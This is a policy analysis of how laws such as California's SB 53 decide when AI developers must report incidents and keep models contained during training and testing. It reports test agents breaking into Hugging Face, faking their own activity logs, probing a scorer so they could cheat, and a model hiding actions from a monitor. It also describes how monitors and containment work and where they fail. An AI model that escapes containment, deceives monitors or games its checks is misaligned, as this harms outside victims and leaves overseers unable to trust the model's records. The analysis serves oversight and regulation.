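Legislators can start a duty at release or internal use, or make it depend on computing power, the model's capabilities or the company's size. Existing laws mix these triggers. SB 53, for example, identifies frontier models by computing power and large developers by revenue, and attaches some duties to deployment and others to internal use.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Cost to research |
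|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Products that customers are about to use | Training, testing, and prototypes that stay in-house | Low, because experiments stay free until launch |
| Internal use | Coding agents and automated research inside the company | Tests before staff rely on the model | Moderate, because researchers may need approval for experimental tools |
| Computing power | Large models, from the planning of the training run | Efficient smaller models; abilities gained after training | Low for most universities, but harmless large models also count |
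| Capability | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities that nobody has tested for | High, because companies must test models to learn whether the duty applies |
| Company size | All stages of work at the biggest developers | Small companies with dangerous models | None for small laboratories; large ones carry it on harmless projects too |

Release is the easiest event to prove. Internal use is harder to date, so Kwon and Casper suggest looking at what the model does. A duty could begin when the company relies on the model's work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's research model would have met the last test in July, whatever OpenAI called the model. But only the company knows when it has reduced the safeguards, and researchers often have good reasons to do so.

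Computing power is much easier to measure. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, images or video. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25, and SB 53 applies above 10^26. A company can estimate the total fairly well before training begins, so a duty can start early. Article 52 of the Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold. The provider may learn this before training ends. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a model of the required size.

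These thresholds become outdated. Apollo's report used an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. At that rate, matching the abilities of a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, which is below California's threshold, and about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, which is below the EU's as well. The Commission can update the threshold or designate a smaller model individually, but it has to know about the model first.

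The computing power used to train a model also doesn't reflect how long the model later works on a task. That mattered in July because OpenAI let its agents reason for far longer than customers can. Kwon and Casper mention a limit on the total computing power that a model may use in operation before the duties begin. This would be hard to evade and would restrict how long an unassessed model could run, but it would count computing power used for harmless translations the same as computing power used for attempts at hacking.

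Of the possible triggers for legal duties, capability is closest to what people fear. Developers already use capability triggers in their safety policies. Pistillo quotes one from Anthropic, for a model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher". But someone has to test for the capability before the duty begins, so this trigger cannot protect outsiders from the first test. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during this kind of test. Precautions for testing therefore need a different trigger. Companies might also avoid tests that they expect a model to pass, or test agents one at a time and miss what they can do in a group.

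Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the company instead of the model in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). Under their proposal, a fact about the developer, such as its annual spending on AI research and development, would trigger the duties. Thresholds for individual models go out of date as training methods change, and much of the risk comes from how a company behaves across all its work, including its security and its internal use of models. A rule aimed at big spenders would also spare start-ups and university researchers.

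Whether a law measures developers by spending or revenue affects which ones it covers. SB 53's duties on internal use apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A well-funded laboratory that has trained a frontier model but sells nothing would escape these duties, even though it uses the model only internally. A spending test would cover that laboratory.

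A company's size is a less reliable guide to danger than its model's capability. A small company may build a capable model cheaply as methods improve, or remove the safeguards from another developer's released large model. Companies might also move risky work into a separate firm, although SB 53 makes this harder by counting affiliates together. Legislators could keep a capability trigger for small companies, but some of them would then have to run expensive tests.

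The company-based approach has a clear advantage for regulating the largest developers, because a duty to keep tests from reaching other people's computers would have applied to OpenAI in July regardless of whether its research model was a product, a prototype or a tool in internal use. The duty would not automatically apply to a contractor such as Irregular, which tests models for much bigger companies. To cover those tests, legislators would have to make developers responsible for tests they pay others to run.

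## How large a harm must be, and who must be told

California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The law expressly covers internal use, and developers must say in any incident report whether internal use played a part. But state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack, because the law requires reports of only a few very serious kinds of incident. Those reports go to a state office, and the law does not require the developer to tell the victim.

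### What SB 53 counts as a reportable incident

SB 53 depends on a definition of "catastrophic risk", which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill written just before the final votes, sets out in full. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

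- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident rule can exclude a lot of damage. Suppose a model under test breaks into 2,000 small firms over a year and costs each $1 million. The total is $2 billion, but if each break-in counts as a separate incident, none reaches the $1 billion that the law requires.

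Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which come in four types.

| Type | What must happen | Did the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury | No. Nobody has reported an injury or a theft of weights |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction, but no published loss comes near $1 billion |
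| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Deception | A frontier model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour do not count | Disputed |

The thresholds are uneven, because a loss of control must be reported if it breaks one person's arm but not if it only exposes a company's private code. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, OpenAI's witness would not say whether his company had lost control of its agents in the legal sense. The company would not have had to report the attack either way, because it injured nobody.

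### The dispute over deception

Deception is the only type of incident that requires no injury or financial loss. The attack meets some of the conditions for deception more clearly than others.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which sounds like an attempt to subvert monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the false entries METR found were small, obvious experiments, and that the agents escaped by exploiting software flaws, which is not deception in itself. The motive METR identified is better evidence of deception. The agents wanted to know how the automatic scorer worked because they expected it to reject flags obtained by cheating. If the scorer counts as one of OpenAI's controls, they were preparing to deceive it. But the law refers to a model that "uses" deceptive techniques, so preparation may not be enough.

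The exception for evaluations probably does not apply. It covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on practice targets. In the committee's analysis, the exception applies only to the deception category, although Mission Local describes the whole reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

The most difficult condition is the increase in catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents that can take over a technology company's servers could perhaps do the same to a hospital or a water utility, where an attack might injure many people. But these agents were looking for information about a test, they ran their destructive cloud commands only as simulations, and OpenAI has since locked the research model away. The definition does not specify how large an increase is "material".

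The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the reports, and Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told the August hearing that the attack had not met the threshold. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) records his exchange with the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, in which they discussed injuries and the $1 billion figure but not deception. The hearing's background paper, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also omits deception from its summary of the reporting duty. Cal OES may have considered the argument and rejected it, but it has not publicly explained its reasoning. California's attorney general is investigating the attack and can sue a large developer that fails to make a required report, so a court could still disagree with Cal OES.

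Another OpenAI case fits the deception category better. In July the company paused a model that had got around internal controls and disguised its actions from a monitor. The model was in internal use, so the exception for evaluations is unlikely to apply. The main question is whether its behaviour demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic's break-ins fit SB 53's reporting requirement less well. The company's witness told the hearing that an outside evaluator had left the test environment connected to the internet, and that Claude had not broken out of anything. There is no sign that Claude deceived Anthropic. The witness also said that one of the models was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving non-frontier models, however serious the harm.

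### How the threshold became so high

Snow acknowledged that California had learned of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Bauer-Kahan said the law left "gaping holes", because a cyberattack can be very serious without causing $1 billion in damage. Snow replied that Cal OES was reviewing the thresholds. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

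The legislature had narrowed the bill to meet objections. According to the committee's analysis, the amendments limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm, so some near misses no longer counted. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed independent audits that would have started in 2030.

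State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack because it could apply in several ways. He has an interest in defending his own bill, but the committee's description of it gives his claim some support. Under SB 1047, developers could have faced penalties if a model damaged or stole property, and the description includes no $1 billion minimum. But that passage concerns penalties, so it does not establish that OpenAI would have had to report the attack.

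Wiener was more satisfied with SB 53 before the attack. In February 2026 he said it would make a good national standard, though he expected the audits to return eventually, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Newsom's office points out that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

### OpenAI's request to change the law

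On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could bypass an outside organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent a company's internal security.

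This wording closely fits the Hugging Face attack and sets no minimum loss. It also covers behaviour that could cause a breach but has not yet done so, which would include some near misses. But it would not cover the case of the architect whose drawings a test model deleted. Her server was badly protected, so the model may have bypassed no security controls, and it destroyed her files without revealing them to anyone. The wording might also exclude a model that hijacked a stranger's computer only to use its processing power, or one that had moved from testing to ordinary internal use.

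This part of the request concerns monitoring, not reporting. A company could detect an intrusion and still have no duty to tell the state unless the legislature also changed the definition of a critical safety incident.

OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year, and there is no sign that the request had changed the law by November. That month, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as something California needed to do.

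### Reporting deadlines

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act sets a general deadline of 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines that depend on the type of harm.

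| Rule | Deadline for telling an authority | Duty to tell the victim |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | None |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | None |
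| EU data protection law | 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | Yes, without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
| California data-breach law | The attorney general receives a copy of the notice if it goes to more than 500 residents | Yes, normally within 30 days |

SB 53's 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents. Suppose that a model under test takes control of a hospital's ventilators but has not yet hurt anyone. Unless the model also deceived its developer, the event does not become a critical safety incident, and the 24 hours do not begin, until a patient is injured. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* reads the rule in much the same way. Other laws or decency might lead the developer to call the hospital sooner, but SB 53 would not require it.

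The EU Code fits the Hugging Face attack better. It treats cyberattacks as a form of serious cybersecurity breach and sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar loss. A company must still decide whether a breach is "serious". The duty to report also applies only to models that the AI Act covers, which may not include OpenAI's research model.

A shorter deadline would have made little difference in July. OpenAI took nine days to discover the attack, then announced its role the day after learning of it, which met even New York's 72-hour deadline. A deadline that runs from discovery gives a company no reason to discover an incident sooner, and may encourage it to put off looking.

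### The regulator, the public and the victim

A report to a regulator may never reach the public. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Cal OES and the attorney general may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. According to the law firm Goodwin, they must first consider risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027 the public gets an annual summary that combines the incidents and leaves out the companies' names.

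The 2026 incidents show how this secrecy could leave other break-ins undiscovered. Anthropic's witness told the August hearing that her company checked its own records because OpenAI had published what happened at Hugging Face. The check found three break-ins. If OpenAI had filed only a confidential report with Cal OES, Anthropic might not have looked, and the three organisations affected might not have found out.

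Victims need different information than regulators do, and they need it sooner. They have to know which system the model entered, when, what it took and which passwords to replace. A regulator that receives a report could pass these details on, but none of the three AI rules in the table requires the developer to tell victims directly.

Data-breach laws do require notice to victims. In California, a business that discovers a breach of certain personal information, such as social security numbers or passwords for online accounts, must notify the affected residents. EU law covers a wider range of personal data but requires notice to individuals only when the breach is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk.

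However, data-breach laws place the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data. After the July attack, Hugging Face might have had to notify its users, depending on what the agents copied, but OpenAI would not have had to notify Hugging Face. The laws were written for intrusions by criminals, who would not notify their victims. When the intruder is a model under test, its developer is a known company with records of what the model did. The laws also cover only personal information, so they would not help a company whose source code a model copied, or the architect whose drawings were deleted.

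A closer precedent in California's law is the rule that a business storing personal information for someone else must tell the owner immediately when it discovers a breach. The business may be the only one that knows. The same reasoning supports requiring developers to tell the owner of any outside system that their models enter without permission. The requirement could allow a short delay when the police ask for one, as data-breach laws already do.

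Hugging Face would have gained little from such a duty, because it had already found the intrusion. The duty would have mattered more to the people whose exposed logins OpenAI's agents used in May, because OpenAI didn't publish an account of that activity until about three months later. It would have mattered most in the Medicare case, where months passed before the Australian government heard about an intrusion into its portal.

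### Other ways for the state to find out

Incident reports depend on a company noticing harm and admitting to it. SB 53 provides for other sources of information, though most still rely on people inside the company.

Developers send the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use even when nothing has gone wrong. An earlier version of the bill would have made the underlying risk assessments public, but the legislature changed this to a confidential summary. Goodwin notes that developers may redact the summary to protect trade secrets or security. The summaries cover only catastrophic risk, so a company could leave out its agents' use of strangers' logins if it considered this a minor security problem.

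Members of the public may report critical safety incidents, so Hugging Face could have reported the attack without waiting for OpenAI. But its report would have been subject to the same definition of a critical safety incident, and Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. A victim may also be unable to say which company's model was responsible, as Hugging Face was when it announced the attack.

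New York will require companies to register, so the state will at least know which ones to ask. California has no such requirement. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI had enough revenue to count as a large one. If that was right, Anthropic had no duty at the time to report incidents under SB 53. Newer models may have changed this, but at the August hearing Bauer-Kahan said it was still unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

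A federal law could cover developers in every state. If Congress passed the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act, Cal OES might be able to accept compliance with it in place of California's own reporting rules. SB 53 allows this only for federal standards at least as strict as its own.

### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee may know about a problem long before the company reports it. California already protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, which now includes violations of SB 53. An employee could therefore tell the attorney general that her company had hidden a critical safety incident or published a misleading account of its safety work.

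SB 53 adds protection for reporting some dangers that break no law, but only for "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition could cover anyone who works on information security or only a small safety team, and that courts may have to decide. The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk. The Institute points out that the wording suggests an expected 49 deaths would not be enough, while New York's general whistleblower law covers a significant danger to even one person.

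Suppose an OpenAI engineer had wanted to warn the state in late June, when a monitoring tool showed agents exchanging messages during a test. The agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face, and the messages did not obviously break any law. She would have had to show reasonable cause to believe that the messages pointed to a danger of more than 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A cautious lawyer would probably have told her to use the company's internal channel. SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously, update them monthly and pass their concerns to directors every quarter. However, an internal report would not have warned Hugging Face.

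SB 53 does not protect contractors, which is a serious gap because AI companies often hire outsiders to test their models. In the Anthropic case, the evaluator's staff were the people most likely to notice that the test was connected to the internet. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

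The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit by the employee is a greater deterrent. Goodwin explains that once the employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She may also recover her legal fees.

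### The case for and against a lower threshold

Cal OES's worry about lowering the threshold is reasonable. Models under test break rules constantly, and OpenAI's witness said investigators had billions of agent actions to go through after the July attack. A duty to report every forbidden action would send a small state office so many trivial reports that the serious ones would be harder to find.

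A duty to report actual break-ins would produce far fewer reports. Anthropic found three break-ins in about 141,000 test runs, or one in 47,000. At that rate, a company running 10 million tests a year would have about 210 to report, though many might share a cause and fit in one report. Other companies' rates may differ, since Anthropic's depends on how it set up its tests and how well it searched the records. But even several times as many reports would be manageable if most were a page long.

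Confidentiality is a more difficult problem. A report may describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Companies might also search their records less thoroughly if anything they found could lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic's review was voluntary, and a law that punished the company for what it found would discourage further reviews. Legislators could reduce this deterrent by penalising late or missing reports more heavily than the incidents themselves, though victims would still want to be able to sue.

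These drawbacks do not justify a threshold as high as $1 billion. A developer could send the victim and the regulator a short notice whenever its model enters someone else's system without permission, and a full confidential report only when the intrusion exposes private data, disrupts a service or shows that the developer's controls have failed. The notice need not describe how the model works or which flaw it used. A developer can report only the intrusions it notices, so the rule would achieve little unless developers also had to monitor their tests.

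## Safety duties during training and testing

Governments already regulate some kinds of research before anyone has a product to sell. Stix and colleagues looked for lessons for AI in seven industries, from nuclear reactors to new medicines. They focused on dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, because their harm can spread quickly and may be irreversible. In all three they found rules that make researchers assess and reduce risks, share safety information with particular people, and limit who may use the material.

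### How a pathogen laboratory gets permission to work

A university laboratory in the United States must register with the Federal Select Agent Program before it may hold a sample of the bacterium that causes anthrax for study. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the program together. In its application, the laboratory names the bacterium, the rooms, the planned work and an official responsible for compliance. The certificate lasts up to three years and covers only what the application describes, so the laboratory must request an amendment before it adds another pathogen or a new kind of work. A few experiments need separate approval, including some that would make a listed microbe resistant to drugs.

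Everyone with access to the bacterium needs government approval, which follows an FBI background check. The laboratory must write a containment plan suited to the danger of the work, which may mean sealed rooms and filtered air. It must also hold a drill at least once a year. Government inspectors may arrive unannounced and copy its records. If the bacterium escapes or goes missing, the laboratory must tell the authorities immediately.

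These duties apply to anyone who possesses the bacterium, so they bind a contractor that stores it as well as a university that studies it. A similar rule for AI would cover a testing firm such as Irregular whenever it ran a dangerous model.

The comparison with software fails in several places. Officials can list dangerous pathogens because scientists already know what most of them do, whereas a developer may not know what a model can do until it has trained and tested it. Unlike anthrax bacteria in a freezer, a model in training changes every day, so a certificate would soon be out of date. Bacteria don't search for flaws in their containment, but OpenAI's agents found flaws in the software around them, so a developer has to keep testing its containment against the model it is currently training. However, a developer can record everything a model does and replay the recording to test a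 new safeguard, which no laboratory can do with an infection.

Stix and colleagues recommend that AI companies limit which staff can use the strongest internal models, set up a team and a board to supervise internal use, and give safety documents to selected employees and government agencies. Under these recommendations the company would give its own approval, whereas the anthrax laboratory needs approval from an outside official. Stix and colleagues say they addressed companies because their report was limited in scope, not because they think companies are the best place to intervene.

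### Isolation and monitoring

Isolation prevents a model from reaching computers outside the experiment, and monitoring detects what it does during the experiment. SB 53 leaves the details of both to developers. Ziosi and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify": companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own precautions, and public bodies check them.

OpenAI tightened its precautions after the Hugging Face attack. Its earlier monitoring had focused on internal use and frontier runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for finishing tasks. It had missed some other runs in which models could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors check a model's internal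 activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a suspicious finding. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity.

In October OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages and simulated sites instead. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the new environment so that staff can find its weaknesses. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central switch, Control Room, that can cut off a research job's access to its model within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every job loses access.

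The early results are encouraging, but most of them come from OpenAI. The company claims that the new monitoring would have caught the July attack more than a day before the break-in. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this claim rests on a replay of the recorded activity, in which the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. OpenAI already knew what that attack looked like, so the replay was an easier test than an unfamiliar attack would be. A real incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

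In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

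OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their output, and the new security rules have delayed its research. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned that disconnecting data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams to wherever the centres are, such as Iowa. He doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. Stored web pages reduce part of that burden, because a model can use them to practise online research without reaching a real site. Anthropic had also begun to restrict its newest models' internet access two weeks earlier, so OpenAI was not entirely alone.

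Regulators can enforce only some of these promised precautions. Under SB 53 a large developer must follow its own published safety framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A promise made only in a blog post is not part of that framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses Californian and EU law, covers models the company has released and, "in some cases", models in internal use. The attorney general might therefore struggle to enforce the 30-minute rule for a prototype. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* promises safeguards during development regardless of release plans, but only for models that reach its "Critical" level of capability.

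Isolating a model during training and testing protects outsiders better than any rule about a chatbot's answers, because a model without internet access cannot break into their computers. But outsiders have no right to demand that a developer isolate its model, and they cannot check whether it has.

### A safety case before a run continues

A company may have isolation and monitoring in place and wrongly think they are enough. A safety case is supposed to settle whether they are. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the method to decisions about training and other development as well as deployment. The writer of a safety case must explain why the test results justify going ahead, whereas a checklist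 only requires someone to run the tests.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways as their capabilities grow.

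OpenAI's guidelines deal with alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. In effect the company must show that training is not teaching the model to misbehave, that a misbehaving model could not reach anyone outside, and that staff would notice in time to stop it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the evidence:

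- **Alignment.** Staff and AI agents search the training tasks for ways to cheat, and the scoring penalises models that use them. The company also tracks whether a model recognises that it is in a test, because such a model might behave well only while someone is checking.
- **Containment.** Partly trained versions of the model attack the test environment and every service the model could touch.
- **Monitoring.** Detectors catch nearly all misbehaviour, and the company stores transcripts so that nobody can alter them, which matters because agents planted false entries in July.

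Some of this evidence is risky to collect. A partly trained model might escape when it is tested on attacking its own container, so OpenAI wants a safety analysis before that test as well.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* says that OpenAI would have a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist judge the safety case, and that each should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to Raj.

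All of these judges work for the company, and some of them want the run to succeed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the board and ordinary technical staff should have vetoes too. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but would still not make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced system.

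The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model could pass and then cause harm when employees start using it. OpenAI's November account partly fills this gap by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions.

In December OpenAI proposed that all developers prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. The levels would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the requirement.

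### State laws and bills on outside audits

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers' safety work. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that under SB 315, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must give the auditor everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published.

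LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) requires a developer's safety framework to address risks from internal use, so the audit can cover more than released products. However, the auditor decides whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* puts it, not whether a particular training run is safe. A company is less likely to violate its framework if it promises little about training. The framework also concerns catastrophic risks, so an auditor could pass a company whose models had repeatedly caused small break-ins.

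Two California bills from 2025 dealt more with who should check AI models. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify models. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers with a certificate would have gained a defence against some claims for injury or property damage. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would have published information about them and accepted complaints of misconduct. It would not have required developers to hire an auditor.

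The main argument for private certification is speed. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough. He wants the government to authorise several private bodies that compete on cost and methods. Developers that join and meet a higher standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Hugging Face could still sue under Ball's plan, because OpenAI's own test harmed the company. SB 813's original defence was broader and might have made such a claim harder.

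New York's RAISE Act also originally required audits, but legislators removed the requirement before the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. A new bill, RAISE Act 2.0, would bring back annual audits. According to PYMNTS, it would also require quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out and require a senior officer to certify the company's filings. The bill would cover any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, which could include a laboratory that has no products for sale.

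The present act allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The new bill would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, so a repeat violation that lasted 30 days could cost $90 million. Daily fines give a company a reason to fix a problem quickly, but they affect larger companies less. The maximum daily fine for a first violation is nearly three-quarters of a day's revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, but less than 1% for one that brings in $50 billion a year.

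### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside the company can examine a training run while it is under way, whereas an annual audit may come months after the run has finished. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two study how models work internally. Apollo will send a team of six for four months to examine four claims of the kind a safety case needs: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

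In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise, because they receive only what each assessment needs. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

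OpenAI presents the agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord, which Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

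The measures differ most in who can enforce them, and none gives an injured outsider a claim.

| Measure | Status | Who enforces it | What it does for third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's isolation and monitoring | Promise | OpenAI; California, for anything in the company's published framework | Keeps models off their computers if it works |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Promise, and a proposal for other companies | OpenAI's managers, under a board committee | May stop a dangerous run |
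| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | State attorney general | Checks precautions against catastrophic risk; bars private lawsuits |
| California SB 813 | Bill from 2025 | Private certifiers, under the attorney general | Could encourage precautions, but weakens some injury claims |
| California AB 1405 | Bill from 2025 | A state agency, against auditors | Helps indirectly, through more reliable audits |
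| RAISE Act 2.0 | Bill | Probably the office that enforces the present act | Discourages violations; fines do not compensate them |
| Evaluators inside companies | Promise and private contracts | The parties to each contract | May reveal a danger before it reaches them |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | Nobody | Depends on what each company does |

### One training run under these duties

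Suppose the model that deleted the architect's drawings was partway through a ten-week training run in 2028, learning to free up disk space. Its developer was large enough to need an audit. Before the run, the safety case included a claim that the model could not reach any outside computer. An earlier version of the model had tried to get out and failed, so the three managers approved.

In the fourth week, an engineer changes a network setting and accidentally opens a route to the internet. Twelve days later, at 10:00, the model finds the route, reaches the architect's server and deletes her files within a minute. Monitoring flags the connection at 10:15. By 10:45 staff still cannot rule out a breach, so they stop the job, and the model's output ends 35 seconds later. A system like this would have given Hugging Face more than a day's warning, but it gives the architect none.

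Monitoring still helps the owner of a server that the model has already entered. The developer can use the records to identify whose server it was and tell her what happened while she may still be able to recover the files. Monitoring also stops the model before it reaches anyone else.

The safety case failed because it described the network as it was before the run, and nobody revised it after the engineer changed the setting. The developer could have avoided this by making approval lapse whenever someone changed the containment, much as the anthrax laboratory must amend its certificate before it changes its work. The engineer would then have needed a second person to check the setting. Applying this rule to every change would slow down a laboratory where researchers change training environments every day, so it should cover only changes that could open a connection to the outside.

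The Illinois auditor arrives months later. If the developer's framework promised a review of such changes, the auditor can report that nobody did one. If not, the auditor may well find that the company substantially complied, since losing one architect's drawings falls far short of a catastrophe. An Apollo team on site might not have caught the problem either, because it would have been looking for models that secretly work against their developers, and this model was openly doing its task.

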